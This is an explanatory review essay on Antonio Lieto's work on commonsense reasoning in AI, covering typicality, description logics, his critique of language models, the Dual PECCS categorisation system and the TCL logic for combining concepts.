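# Antonio Lieto on Commonsense Reasoning as a Gap in AI

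## What Lieto says AI is missing

Antonio Lieto is a cognitive scientist and computer scientist at the University of Salerno in Italy. He earned his doctorate there in 2012 with a thesis on knowledge representation, the part of AI that deals with how programs store knowledge. He then worked at the University of Turin until 2023, when he returned to Salerno as an associate professor. Since his first papers, he has argued that AI lacks a kind of everyday reasoning that people do without noticing, and that research on human concepts can help supply it.

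A household example illustrates most of the relevant ideas. Someone calls out that there is a bird in the kitchen. Her flatmate opens the window, assuming the bird can fly out. When she adds that the bird is a penguin, he shuts the window and opens the door.

The flatmate relied on typicality, the degree to which a property or a member is characteristic of a category. Flying is typical of birds, although penguins can't fly and bats can. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed in the 1970s that people also see some members of a category as more typical than others, for example a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. Psychologists disagree about why. Some think people store a prototype, a summary of the category's typical properties, and compare new cases with it. Others think people store exemplars, which are remembered individual members. Someone who once saw a penguin at the zoo can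 recognise the next one as a bird because it resembles the first, even if it fits the prototype badly.

The change of mind about the window is an example of nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. In classical logic, a proved conclusion stays proved no matter how many facts are added. Lieto's criticism of AI began with ontologies, which are formal, machine-readable descriptions of the concepts in a domain and their relations. If the flatmate were a household robot, an ontology might hold its knowledge that penguins are birds and birds are animals.

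### From ontologies to AI as a whole

In *Cognitive heuristics for commonsense reasoning in the next generation of AI systems*, an online lecture hosted in Riga in May 2022, Lieto defined commonsense reasoning as every inference that is not deductive. That includes induction (from cases to a general rule), abduction (from an observation to its most likely explanation) and default reasoning (assuming the normal case until there is evidence against it). Lieto defines the term by the form of inference, whereas many AI researchers define it by subject matter, such as knowing that a tipped glass spills. His definition therefore includes a doctor's inference from symptoms to a disease but excludes a child's conclusion that penguins lay eggs because all birds do.

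Lieto describes commonsense reasoning broadly but works on only part of it. His systems and most of his examples concern typical properties of concepts, so they provide evidence mainly about default reasoning and much less about abduction.

The claim was also much narrower at first. *The Computational Representation of Concepts in Formal Ontologies* (2010), which Lieto wrote with the philosopher Marcello Frixione, his co-author on most of the early work, was about one family of tools, the languages engineers use to write ontologies for the web. Their *Representing Concepts in Formal Ontologies* (2012) explained why the problem matters in practice. A person who doesn't know that dogs usually bark, mostly have four legs and wag their tails when happy has not really grasped the concept of a dog. Yet none of these properties is necessary or sufficient for being a dog. A program that leaves them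 out represents dogs badly for most purposes.

Frixione and Lieto added that people rely on typical traits even when they know a strict definition. Most people know that water is H2O, but they recognise it because it is a colourless, odourless liquid. A machine usually can't run a chemical analysis either, so it has to rely on the same traits. Frixione and Lieto therefore saw the habit as necessary for any agent, natural or artificial, with limited access to the relevant facts, rather than as a defect of the human mind.

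By 2020 Lieto was criticising AI in general. In a workshop paper that year, *What cognitive research can do for AI*, he and the Turin logician Gian Luca Pozzato called commonsense reasoning "a notorious problem in AI still in search of a suitable solution". They wrote that people find commonsense tasks easy because evolution has equipped them with heuristics, rules that need little time or knowledge. They thought AI had lost this source of ideas when it drifted apart from cognitive science in the mid-1980s. Lieto's book *Cognitive Design for Artificial Minds* (2021) developed this criticism into a research programme. It covers the history of the separation, ways of modelling artificial systems on natural ones, and the Minimal Cognitive Grid, a method for rating how closely the two resemble each other.

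The announcement of Lieto's 2022 Riga lecture describes commonsense reasoning as "one of the main open problems" in AI, though it seems intuitive to humans and other animals. Nearly the same sentence appears in the abstracts of other talks from 2021 and 2022 in his publication list on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers.

The diagnosis barely changes over these twelve years: human thought needs concepts that combine freely and concepts that have typical properties, machines have trouble providing both, and research in psychology offers some ideas for how to do it. But the claim becomes much broader. An engineer can check whether the standard web languages of 2010 have a gap by reading a specification. The later claim that this is "one of the main open problems" in AI is a judgement about a whole field, so it needs evidence about every serious kind of system, including neural networks.

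### The case against symbolic AI

The standard languages for ontologies are description logics, in which one writes statements such as $C \sqsubseteq D$, read "every C is a D". Take three of them:

- $Penguin \sqsubseteq Bird$
- $Bird \sqsubseteq Flies$
- $Penguin \sqsubseteq \neg Flies$

The first two lines entail that every penguin flies, while the last states that none does. All three can be true only if there are no penguins, so the concept is empty. The ontology is still consistent, but it becomes inconsistent once someone adds an individual penguin. *A Description Logic Framework for Commonsense Conceptual Combination* (Lieto and Pozzato, 2018) gives a similar example, in which an ontology where no student works becomes inconsistent when Max, a student with a job, is added.

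The problem comes from the word "every". An engineer can avoid it by leaving flight out, but then the program lacks the information that birds fly. The engineer can also loosen the description until it covers all cases. In a diagram from the 2012 paper, a dog has either one tail or none, and any number of limbs. This is true of every dog but doesn't help much in recognising one. A third option is to invent subclasses. Frixione and Lieto (2014), in *Towards an Extended Model of Conceptual Representations in Formal Ontologies*, imagine an ontology that has to add a class of three-legged dogs, then one of eight-legged dogs, and so on for each new exception.

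The early formats for storing concepts, such as the semantic networks of the 1960s and Marvin Minsky's frames of the 1970s, allowed exceptions, but they were so loosely specified that nobody could prove much about what followed from what. Their successors, the description logics, have a precise semantics and follow the principle of compositionality, by which the meaning of a compound is built from the meanings of its parts. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued that thought itself must have this feature, since anyone who can understand "the cat chases a rat" can also understand "a rat chases the cat". In a description logic, the working students are the overlap of the students and the workers. Typical properties don't combine this way (a typical pet fish is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish), so the designers gave them up. The World Wide Web Consortium then endorsed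 OWL, a language of this family, as its standard for ontologies.

Logicians have been building nonmonotonic logics for this purpose since about 1980. One version adds a typicality operator, $\mathbf{T}$, to a description logic, so that "every bird flies" can be replaced by "typical birds fly", written $\mathbf{T}(Bird) \sqsubseteq Flies$. This is consistent with $\mathbf{T}(Penguin) \sqsubseteq \neg Flies$, even though penguins are birds. The logic ranks individuals from more to less normal. Typical birds are the most normal birds, and penguins only have to rank below them. In a later form of the logic, more specific information overrides more general information, so a typical penguin does not fly although it is a bird. The later form also keeps irrelevant information from blocking a conclusion, so if typical athletes are fit, typical bald athletes are fit too.

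Fuzzy logic is another proposed fix. It lets things belong to a category to a degree. Frixione and Lieto relied on an objection to it that the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith made in 1981. Under the usual fuzzy rule, a thing belongs to a compound category no more than it belongs to either of the parts. But an apple with stripes is a much better example of a striped apple than of an apple.

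Their objections to the nonmonotonic logics were mostly about engineering. One proposal applied its default rules only to individuals that someone had explicitly entered. Another needed a complicated semantics that fitted badly with existing systems. They also cited the computer scientist Pat Hayes, who thought nonmonotonic reasoning "unsafe on the web" except for local uses.

Frixione and Lieto also doubted that these logics are good models of the mind. They drew on dual process theories, which divide thinking into fast, automatic processes and slow, deliberate ones, and thought that handling exceptions probably belongs to the fast kind. Yet as they noted in 2010, adding nonmonotonic reasoning to a description logic tends to make it even harder to compute with, so the model needs extra computation for something people probably do with little effort. The psychologist Barbara Malt also found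 in 1989 that some people sort things by exemplars, a few by prototypes, and others by both. A rule that typical birds fly can represent part of a prototype, but not an exemplar such as a penguin that somebody remembers from the zoo. Frixione and Lieto therefore proposed keeping a strict ontology for deduction and attaching prototypes and exemplars to it, an idea that Lieto later developed in the system Dual PECCS.

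The point about standard description logics still holds, because it follows from what their statements mean. The engineering complaints have held up less well, as Lieto's own later work shows. In 2010 he and Frixione criticized the typicality operator for failing to set irrelevant facts aside. Eight years later he and Pozzato, one of the operator's inventors, based their own logic, TCL, on an improved version without that fault. Frixione and Lieto had shown that the most widely used symbolic tools lacked something, and that the alternatives of the day were awkward and psychologically doubtful. They were not arguing against symbolic AI as such, and wrote in 2012 that a logical semantics is "not necessarily incompatible with prototypical effects".

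### The case against neural AI

Lieto's evidence against neural networks is more recent and more limited, and it concerns particular models that are now old. In the Riga lecture he showed a slide on the problems of GPT-3, a large language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language) that OpenAI released in 2020. The slide refers to tests by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who gave GPT-3 the openings of short texts and looked at how it continued them. Lieto concluded that GPT-3 lacked commonsense reasoning and that completing a text tests prediction, not compositionality.

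These two points are somewhat in tension. If completing texts tests only prediction, then a completion, good or bad, is weak evidence about whether a model can combine concepts. The failures were real, but they were failures of GPT-3, which had no later training in answering questions and simply continued the text it was given. They don't establish a limit for neural networks in general.

Caselli, Lieto and colleagues gave a fuller statement in 2023 in *Sono solo parole* ("They're only words"), an Italian explainer on ChatGPT. *Sono solo parole* discussed GPT-3, GPT-3.5 (which then ran the free ChatGPT) and GPT-4 (then open only to paying users). They argued that such a model has no formal notion of truth, only a probabilistic stand-in for one, and so cannot check a sentence for falsehood before producing it. They wrote that this weakness was most glaring on questions of logic, even elementary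 ones, and cited published surveys of failures in planning and in inferring causes from correlations.

Some of this is beside the point for Lieto's larger claim. Elementary logic is largely deduction, and deduction is precisely what his definition of commonsense reasoning leaves out. A model could be hopeless at syllogisms and still know to open the door for the penguin. (People are often like that.)

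Caselli and colleagues also reported that GPT-4 no longer made many of the mistakes of earlier versions, but they were reluctant to credit the network. They said OpenAI had begun using human annotators on a large scale to revise the system's answers, which contaminated any judgement about what the underlying architecture could do. This was a fair warning about testing a commercial product with well-known questions, but it was only a conjecture about why GPT-4 had improved, and they offered no experiment to support it. Corrections by hand can fix answers to questions that annotators have seen, or to similar questions, but they are a poor explanation of right answers to really new ones.

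The explainer also makes an argument that doesn't depend on mistakes. Lieto distinguishes functional models, which match what a mind does, from structural models, which also partly match how the mind does it. ChatGPT is a functional model because it often gives the same kind of output as a person, but by mechanisms that Caselli and colleagues call completely different. It also doesn't learn as a child does, through social contact and several senses at once. Caselli and colleagues concluded that a theory that explains human answers can't legitimately be used to explain ChatGPT's.

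In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, including Lieto, apply this argument to newer models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. They use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring human-like mechanisms from human-level performance. They point out that many different mechanisms can produce the same answers, so the answers alone can't show which one a model uses. In this form, Lieto's position doesn't weaken as models improve, because it is compatible with a model that never makes a mistake.

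### Three claims that travel together

By now there are three different claims on the table. Lieto often makes them in the same breath, and they need different evidence.

One interpretation of "one of the main open problems", and the one most people will adopt, is that machines fail at commonsense tasks. This claim is about performance at a given date, so a better model can prove it out of date. The slide on GPT-3 supports it only for GPT-3.

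Another claim is that machines do these tasks in an unhuman way. Judging this requires evidence about how they work internally, since test scores can't refute it and mistakes can't establish it when people make them too. A language model's training is nothing like a childhood, which is a good reason to suspect the claim is true, but that doesn't settle how the trained network organises its concepts. According to a passage from the first paper on Dual PECCS, which Lieto reproduces in his slides, a neural network can hold a prototype as a reinforced pattern of connections and an exemplar as a particular pattern of activation. Whether a given language model has anything similar must be determined for that model, and the label "functional" doesn't settle it.

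The remaining claim is that imitating human cognition is a good way to build better machines. It doesn't follow from either of the others. Machines might fail at a task where the best remedy is more data. They might also work unlike humans and do very well. Da Pelo and colleagues use the old comparison with aeroplanes, which fly quite differently from birds, to show that an aeroplane explains little about birds. But the same comparison can be used to argue that one needn't copy a bird to fly.

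Lieto's best argument for imitating human reasoning is the one about water. He seems right that machines, like people, must often decide with partial information and so need something that serves the same purpose as typical properties. This shows that a machine needs defaults of some kind, but not that it should store and use them as people do. Settling that requires building the human-like system and comparing it with the best available rival on the same task. Frixione and Lieto had no such comparison in 2012, and claimed only that systems closer to the human way of organising information "may" give better results in many applications, such as searching for information on the web.

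## Storing a concept in several forms: the Dual PECCS system

Lieto later worked with Daniele Radicioni and Valentina Rho, his colleagues at Turin, to build Dual PECCS, a human-like system that takes a short description of a thing and names its category. The system is also his answer to a problem with cognitive architectures, which are general computer models of the mind's fixed structure. Researchers use these architectures, such as ACT-R and SOAR, to simulate how people remember, learn and solve problems. In *The Knowledge Level in Cognitive Architectures*, Lieto, Lebiere and Oltramari (2017) argue that these programs hold too little knowledge, of too few kinds. Christian Lebiere also co-wrote a standard account of ACT-R, so the criticism comes partly from inside the field.

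### Too little knowledge, of too few kinds

An architecture is supposed to model how a mind handles knowledge of any sort, but researchers usually give it only the facts that the current task requires. This is why Lieto and his co-authors call architectures "general structures without a general content". A person who hears a question about penguins has to find the relevant facts among everything she knows. A program with fifty facts, all about birds, doesn't have to do this, so its success is little evidence that it searches memory as she does. For this reason, Lieto and his co-authors regard small knowledge bases as a scientific problem as well as a technical one. Nakos and Forbus (2024), in *Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture*, report a similar difficulty from their work on another architecture. They think an architecture can't handle more than toy problems without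 a consistent and scalable way to manage knowledge.

The complaint about kinds of knowledge is different for each architecture. SOAR stores symbolic structures used mostly for logical inference, and it does not specify what happens when a typical trait conflicts with a definition. ACT-R can categorise by prototype or by exemplar, but the modeller has to choose the method in advance, and it can't hold both a prototype and exemplars for the same concept. CLARION and a recent version of LIDA can compare things by similarity, but they don't have separate representations for prototypes and exemplars.

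Other researchers had already connected ACT-R to very large stores of facts, including Cyc, an ontology with more than 230,000 concepts, and DBpedia, a machine-readable version of Wikipedia. This addressed the size of ACT-R's knowledge base, but Lieto and colleagues point out that these ontologies contain hardly any typical traits, so ACT-R's method for comparing prototypes has almost no data to use.

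One can accept the complaint about size without a theory of concepts. The complaint about kinds is harder to judge, because it matters mainly if people store several kinds of representation for one concept.

### Heterogeneous proxytypes

Lieto (2014), in *A Computational Framework for Concept Representation in Cognitive Systems and Architectures*, proposed that they do, starting from a theory by the philosopher Jesse Prinz. According to Prinz, long-term memory holds a network of representations for each category, and thinking about the category brings one of them into working memory, the small store of what a person is using at the moment. Prinz called that representation a proxytype because it stands in for the category, and he thought of proxytypes as prototypes.

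In Lieto's version, called heterogeneous proxytypes, the network also holds exemplars and, for concepts that have one, a classical definition. Context determines which of these representations enters working memory, usually the one most similar to what the person perceives. For example, seeing a robin activates the prototype of a bird, while seeing a penguin activates the memory of a penguin seen earlier. Lieto counts these representations as one concept because they all refer to the same thing, whereas pluralists about concepts would count several.

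His evidence includes Barbara Malt's experiment, in which some people used both exemplars and prototypes. He also cites a 1995 study in which the neuroscientists Larry Squire and Barbara Knowlton described a man with profound amnesia who could learn to classify new patterns although he couldn't remember the individual patterns he had seen.

Malt's mixed group matters most here because if each person used only one method, the differences between people would give no reason to store several representations in one mind. The amnesic patient's case suggests that general knowledge of a category can survive without memory of its members. But a program needs a precise rule for choosing which representation to use in a given case, and neither result provides one.

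### Conceptual spaces

Dual PECCS stores prototypes and exemplars in a conceptual space, a geometric model of concepts developed by the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors. The dimensions of the space are qualities such as size, temperature or brightness. Each thing is a point, and similar things are closer together. A concept is a convex region, so everything on a straight line between two members is also a member. The prototype is the centre of the region, and exemplars are points inside the region. Members nearer the centre are more typical.

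In *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures*, Lieto, Chella and Frixione (2017) propose conceptual spaces as a "lingua franca" between neural networks and symbolic systems. In their view, symbolic systems are good at combining concepts and at long chains of reasoning, but they handle typicality badly and their symbols have no built-in connection to the world. Neural networks can classify images and sounds well, but it is hard to tell what their units represent or to get the networks to combine concepts.

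A conceptual space has something in common with both neural networks and symbolic representations. Measurements from a camera can supply the coordinates of a point, and one can also interpret a layer of a neural network as a space. In some simple networks, each unit then corresponds to a prototype. A symbol can name a region of the space. A program could therefore go from an image to a point to the word "zebra", and a person could inspect the middle step.

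The geometry can also represent compound concepts that fuzzy logic cannot handle. Lieto and his co-authors imagine Pina, a zebra with polka dots. She is far from the centre of the zebras and from the centre of the polka-dot things, but she can be close to the centre of their overlap.

Lieto and colleagues' case against purely neural models was already open to challenge in 2017. SPAUN, a large simulation of the brain, represents concepts as vectors derived from the activity of simulated neurons. Researchers using this approach had reproduced experiments on both prototypes and exemplars, and had encoded a vocabulary of human size. Lieto and colleagues acknowledge these results but object that the approach doesn't explain how the processes interact when one concept has several representations. Dual PECCS specifies an interaction, but it takes its coordinates from stored tables, so it doesn't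 test whether a neural network could supply them.

### From a description to a category

In *Dual PECCS*, Lieto, Radicioni and Rho (2016) describe how the program processes an input such as "The big carnivore with yellow fur and black stripes". A parser analyses the sentence, and a simple pattern matcher picks out the features. The program turns these into values on dimensions that the designers fixed in advance, such as size, shape, colour, location, food, movement and parts. The stored prototype of a lion, for example, is beige, lives in a savanna at 40 degrees, walks at 10 km/h and runs at 40.

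Next the program measures how far the description is from the stored points. Within one group of dimensions, such as the three that make up colour, the distance between points $p_1$ and $p_2$ is

$$d(p_1,p_2)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(p_{1,i}-p_{2,i})^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of dimension $i$. Distances from different groups are added together. The 2016 paper codes yellow as (80, −20, 94), beige as (63, 13, 32) and black as (0, 0, 0). With every weight set to 1, yellow is about 72 from beige and 125 from black. Because the program stores points as vectors, it can also use cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In either case it ignores every dimension that the description doesn't mention.

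The quality of these distances depends on the coding. Colours have a natural geometry, but the designers numbered the types of movement, from 1 for swimming and 2 for digging up to 8 for flying. If the program treats those numbers as ordinary coordinates, swimming is much closer to digging than to flying.

To choose between an exemplar and a prototype, the program checks the exemplars first. If the nearest one is closer than a fixed threshold, the program returns it without checking the prototypes. Otherwise it also measures the distance to the prototypes and returns the nearest representation of either kind, choosing the exemplar if there is a tie. The designers took this preference for exemplars from psychological experiments in which people favoured remembered cases.

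All of this belongs to the fast side of the dual process theory. The slow side uses OpenCyc, a public version of Cyc, which is connected to the fast side's store through shared identifiers from WordNet, a database of English words. Dual PECCS uses OpenCyc to check whether the proposed category is consistent with the description. If the check finds a contradiction, the program discards the answer and tries the next nearest one. After a fixed number of failures, it uses the category that OpenCyc gives on its own. The program outputs both the first fast answer and the answer that passed the check.

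The check changes the result for "The very big fish that eats plankton". In the conceptual space, the nearest match is a whale. OpenCyc, however, contains these statements, here slightly shortened:

- $Whale \sqsubseteq Mammal$
- $Mammal \sqsubseteq WarmBlooded$
- $Fish \sqsubseteq ColdBlooded$

It also rules out anything being both warm-blooded and cold-blooded, so no whale can be a fish. The program rejects "whale" and tries the next candidate, the whale shark, which passes. It then returns both "whale" and "whale shark".

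The corrected answer is zoologically accurate, but it makes Dual PECCS less like the people it is supposed to resemble. When Lieto and colleagues discuss this riddle, they give "whale" as the expected answer, and they took the expected answers from human volunteers.

### The riddle tests

In a 2015 conference paper, *A Common-Sense Conceptual Categorization System Integrating Heterogeneous Proxytypes and the Dual Process*, Lieto, Radicioni and Rho tested the program on 90 descriptions. The 2016 paper used 112. In both sets, half the descriptions called for a prototype and half for an exemplar. For example, yellow fur and black stripes should lead to the prototype of a tiger, and white fur and black stripes to the exemplar of a white tiger.

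Thirty volunteers from the computer science and psychology departments at Turin supplied the human answers by naming the thing described. In another experiment, ten doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers studied exemplars, such as a Siberian tiger, and then named both the concept and the representation that came to mind.

| Measure | 90 descriptions (2015) | 112 descriptions (2016) |
|---|---|---|
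| Right concept, features entered by hand | 86 (95.6%) | 100 (89.3%) |
| Right concept, features extracted from the text | 77 (85.6%) | 87 (77.7%) |
| Right representation too, features entered by hand | 74 of 86 (86.0%) | 79 of 100 (79.0%) |
| Right representation too, features extracted from the text | 58 of 77 (75.3%) | 62 of 87 (71.3%) |

The figures for the right representation count only descriptions for which the program had already found the right concept. Starting from the text, Dual PECCS got both the concept and the representation right for 62 of 112 descriptions, or 55%. We can't compare this with a human score, because the researchers treated people's answers as the correct ones.

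With hand-entered features, the program made 21 mistakes about the representation in 2016, and in every one it returned an exemplar where people had a prototype in mind. These mistakes affected more than a third of the 56 descriptions meant for prototypes. For "The animal that eats bananas", people thought of monkeys in general, and the program returned a roloway monkey. When a description mentions only one feature, any exemplar with that feature is a near-perfect match, so the program never gets to the prototype. Lieto and colleagues present the error as a useful discovery because it suggests that the psychological preference for exemplars needs a limit when a description is very general. That is reasonable, but it also means that their rule for choosing a representation is wrong for a common kind of description.

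The ontology contributed very little. In the 2017 paper, Lieto and colleagues report that it confirmed the fast answer in 111 of the 112 cases, all except the plankton-eater. Since the fast answer was right only 87 times, the check let through at least 24 wrong answers. This can happen because the check looks for contradictions, and a wrong animal often doesn't produce one. Lieto and colleagues conclude that the improvement from the slow side was "very limited" for commonsense descriptions. They expect the slow side to do better where definitions matter, as in recognising a triangle from its three sides, but they leave open whether the dual process design belongs in every architecture or only in certain tasks.

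For comparison, they tested Cyc and DBpedia alone on the same 112 descriptions, translating each by hand into a database query. Cyc found the expected answer twice and DBpedia three times. This is good evidence that such ontologies lack information about typical traits, though the comparison is rather one-sided because neither was designed to solve riddles. Lieto, Minieri and colleagues (2015), in *A knowledge-based system for prototypical reasoning*, had built a forerunner of Dual PECCS, and the 2016 paper mentions preliminary results in which it did better than Google, Bing and Wolfram-Alpha.

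Comparing Dual PECCS with a program that learns from text would have been more informative. Lieto, Chella and Frixione did discuss word embeddings, which place words in a space according to the words they appear with. They thought embeddings were less suitable for representing knowledge, because the dimensions have no clear meaning and the models aren't designed for reasoning with prototypes. But neither the 2015 nor the 2016 paper compares embeddings with Dual PECCS on the riddles.

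### How far the method reaches

Neuropsychologists, linguists and philosophers wrote the descriptions for a study of how the brain's visual areas respond to words. That is better than having the system's developers write the test themselves, but the test isn't fully independent of them. Lieto and Radicioni took part in that project, which also helped to fund Dual PECCS. According to the 2016 paper, they also designed the current format for stored knowledge to suit the test, and built the pattern matcher for its simple sentences. They acknowledge that the matcher would not scale to more complex ones.

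The drop in accuracy between the two tests is also a concern. If the larger set includes the original 90 descriptions and the program did equally well on them, the program found the right concept for only 14 of the 22 new ones, even with features entered by hand.

The researchers have shown that Dual PECCS can work with several cognitive architectures. They first connected it to ACT-R and CLARION. In ACT-R, they added a new kind of memory request, which returns the stored item nearest to the description on all the dimensions it mentions. In CLARION, they assigned the conceptual space to the layer for implicit knowledge and the ontology to the layer for explicit knowledge. Lieto, Radicioni and colleagues (2016), in *Towards a Unifying Framework for Conceptual Representation and Reasoning in Cognitive Systems*, added SOAR and LIDA. They argue that this is more than a software exercise because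 each connection respects the architecture's own constraints. Dual PECCS gives ACT-R an automatic choice between exemplars and prototypes, which it had lacked. The riddles can't show whether it improves anything else the architectures do.

Dual PECCS does less to address the complaint that architectures know too little. Its ontology, Cyc, is huge but could solve only two of the riddles on its own. The conceptual space, which produced nearly all the useful results, held only 300 concepts in the 2017 test.

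Lieto and his colleagues respond by filling the space automatically. Their program takes a word in a particular sense, collects related concepts from ConceptNet, a large network of commonsense statements, and converts them into values on the dimensions. This removes much of the manual labour, but people still have to design the dimensions, and so far they have done so mainly for animals and physical objects. It is not obvious what coordinates a debt or a promise would have. Lieto, Lebiere and Oltramari acknowledged that a "huge gap" in size remained between such spaces and the big ontologies.

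Some everyday judgements also depend on more than resemblance. People think that a dog made up to look like a raccoon is still a dog, because they have a rough theory of what makes an animal a dog. *Heterogeneous Proxytypes Extended* (Lieto, 2019) proposed an algorithm called DELTA for such cases. It compares a new thing with a stored theory of the category as well as with prototypes and exemplars, and the theory can take precedence over the prototype. Lieto suggested storing these theories as Bayesian networks, which represent how facts make one another more or less probable, but he had not finished adding them to Dual PECCS.

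## Combining typical concepts: the logic TCL

Dual PECCS finds a category for a single thing, such as a yellow animal with black stripes. People can also combine two categories into a new one, and they often understand the new concept the first time they hear it. To reproduce this ability, Lieto and Gian Luca Pozzato designed TCL (Typicality-based Compositional Logic), a description logic that combines the typical properties of two concepts.

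### The pet fish problem

A typical pet is furry and warm, and a typical fish is greyish, but a typical pet fish is none of these things and is usually red. In 1981 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith used cases like this to argue that prototypes don't compose.

If concepts were simply prototypes, anyone with the prototypes of pet and fish should be able to build the prototype of pet fish from them. But adding the two lists of properties gives a warm, furry, grey animal, and keeping only the properties that pets and fish share leaves almost nothing. Neither method can produce "red", nor can any other selection from the lists, because it is on neither of them. Since people do combine concepts, Fodor concluded that concepts can't be prototypes.

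Others, including the psychologist James Hampton and Jesse Prinz, thought that prototypes and compositionality could be reconciled. Lieto and Pozzato agree, and offer TCL as a further argument for this view.

### Typicality, degrees of belief, and a dominant concept

TCL starts from statements with the typicality operator, $\mathbf{T}(C) \sqsubseteq D$ ("typical Cs are Ds"). It also keeps the strict statements of an ordinary description logic, such as "every fish lives in water". When a strict statement conflicts with a typical one, the strict one takes precedence.

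Each typicality statement then gets a degree of belief, a number above 0.5 and no higher than 1. For example, $0.6 :: \mathbf{T}(Fish) \sqsubseteq Greyish$ means that one believes to degree 0.6 that typical fish are greyish. Lieto and Pozzato exclude lower numbers because a property isn't typical if one doubts it more than one believes it. TCL has no method for finding the degrees, so whoever applies it must supply them.

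The remaining part of TCL comes from Hampton's work on how people combine concepts, in which one concept usually dominates the other. TCL calls the dominant concept the head ("fish" in "pet fish") and the other the modifier. The head of an English compound is usually its last noun, but Lieto and Pozzato found no rule that always works, so they choose the head by hand. For "stone lion" they chose "stone", since a stone lion shares little with a lion except its shape. To build an anti-hero from a hero and a villain, they made "villain" the head.

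### Working out the pet fish

A scenario is a decision, for every typical property of the two concepts, to keep it or leave it out. With $n$ properties there are $2^n$ scenarios. TCL treats the properties as independent, so the probability of a scenario is

$$P = \prod_{i\ \text{kept}} p_i \prod_{j\ \text{left out}} (1 - p_j)$$

where $p_i$ is the degree of belief in property $i$. Lieto and Pozzato give fish four typical properties and pets three, which makes 128 scenarios. The table lists them, with the factor that each contributes to the scenario TCL finally selects.

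| Typical property | Degree | Kept? | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish: not affectionate | 0.8 | yes | 0.8 |
| Fish: greyish | 0.6 | no | 0.4 |
| Fish: scaly | 0.9 | yes | 0.9 |
| Fish: not warm | 0.8 | yes | 0.8 |
| Pet: lives out of water | 0.9 | no | 0.1 |
| Pet: affectionate | 0.8 | no | 0.2 |
| Pet: warm | 0.8 | no | 0.2 |

The most probable scenario, at 19.9%, keeps all seven properties, but it describes an animal that is both warm and not warm. TCL discards every scenario with such a contradiction. It also discards every scenario in which the pet fish lives out of water, because of the strict statement about fish. This leaves 36 scenarios.

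TCL then goes through the remaining scenarios from most to least probable, grouping those of equal probability into blocks. In each block it discards any scenario that keeps all the head's properties, which Lieto and Pozzato call trivial, and any that keeps a property of the modifier over a conflicting property of the head. If no scenarios are left, it moves to the next block.

The first block has a probability of 0.138% and contains four scenarios, all of them greyish and scaly. One keeps everything typical of fish, so it is trivial. The others make the fish affectionate, warm or both, which gives the typical properties of pets priority over those of fish. The next block, at 0.092%, contains the same four scenarios without "greyish". Three of them again give pet properties priority, so TCL selects the fourth, and the compound inherits its properties with their original degrees. A typical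 pet fish is therefore scaly (0.9), not affectionate (0.8) and not warm (0.8), and like every fish it lives in water.

### Why the grey disappears

This is the right answer, but TCL reaches it in an odd way. Because every degree is above 0.5, keeping a property always makes a scenario more probable than leaving it out. In most cases, TCL therefore keeps every property that doesn't conflict with the head, then drops the head's weakest property. It drops "greyish" because 0.6 is the lowest number on the fish's list. The properties of pets don't affect this choice, so with the same numbers TCL would also drop "greyish" for a frozen fish.

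Following Hampton, Lieto and Pozzato hold that a compound that inherits everything obvious explains nothing about how people combine concepts. They therefore consider some surprise necessary, which is why they drop something. But the rule forces a surprise on every compound, even those that don't need one.

The result also depends heavily on the degrees assigned to the properties. In another version of the example, Lieto and Pozzato give "greyish" and "scaly" the same degree, 0.8, and the procedure ends in a tie between a scaly fish that isn't grey and a grey fish without scales. They accept this because the right answer is at least among those selected. TCL can fail even when the property that should disappear doesn't have the highest degree, contrary to what they say. Raising "greyish" to 0.85 in the original example leaves it below "scaly", but TCL then keeps "greyish" and drops either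 "not affectionate" or "not warm".

"Red" doesn't appear in the compound TCL produces for pet fish. Lieto and Pozzato point out that one can add it afterward without causing a contradiction, and they count this as handling the emergence of new properties. But a standard description logic would also accept a statement that pet fish are red, as long as no strict statement conflicted with it. The hardest part of Fodor's challenge was to get "red" from the concepts of pet and fish, and in TCL a person has to add it by hand. People probably don't get it from those concepts either, but from memories of goldfish they have seen. Such memories are exemplars, which Dual PECCS can store and TCL can't.

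In their 2020 workshop paper, Lieto and Pozzato claim that the three ingredients are each necessary, and sufficient only together, for such problems. In the pet fish example, the operator permits exceptions, the degrees determine which properties are dropped, and the priority of the head concept keeps "affectionate" out of the combination. But "grey" is removed by the ban on trivial scenarios, a separate rule that one could change without changing the other three.

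They also apply TCL to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's Linda problem. Linda is bright, outspoken and concerned with social justice, and most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be correct, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Lieto and Pozzato score each category by how well its typical properties match Linda's, and "feminist bank teller" gets 1.56 while "bank teller" gets 0. The zero isn't surprising, since the only typical properties they gave bank tellers were being calm and not fighting for social justice. They defend imitating the mistake with the example of a 250-kilogram animal with thick fur and long claws. "Mammal" is a safer guess than "dangerous mammal", but anyone who meets the animal should treat it as dangerous and run.

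Lieto and Pozzato prove that reasoning in TCL is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time it takes grows exponentially with the size of the knowledge base. The same is true of $\mathcal{ALC}$, the standard description logic that TCL extends, so adding typicality doesn't put reasoning in a higher complexity class. This answers the worry Frixione and Lieto had in 2010 that handling exceptions makes a description logic even harder to compute with. TCL still isn't fast, because the number of scenarios doubles with every property, and twenty properties give more than a million.

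### From pet fish to metaphors

*TCL Logic*, Lieto and Pozzato's web page about the project, lists other uses, including inventing tools by combining objects, suggesting new programme genres for the Italian streaming service RaiPlay, and classifying artworks by compound emotions. The most ambitious use is METCL, a system for metaphors that Lieto, Pozzato and Zoia tested against large language models in *The Delta of Thought* (2025).

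METCL follows a theory on which a metaphor puts something in a category. In "my lawyer is a shark", the word "shark" stands for a wider category of shark-like things, and the lawyer is a typical member of it. Researchers call the subject of the metaphor, here the lawyer, the target, and they call the shark the source. On this theory, people understand the metaphor by combining the two concepts. On rival theories, they compare the relations within two domains or use a stored mapping from one domain to the other.

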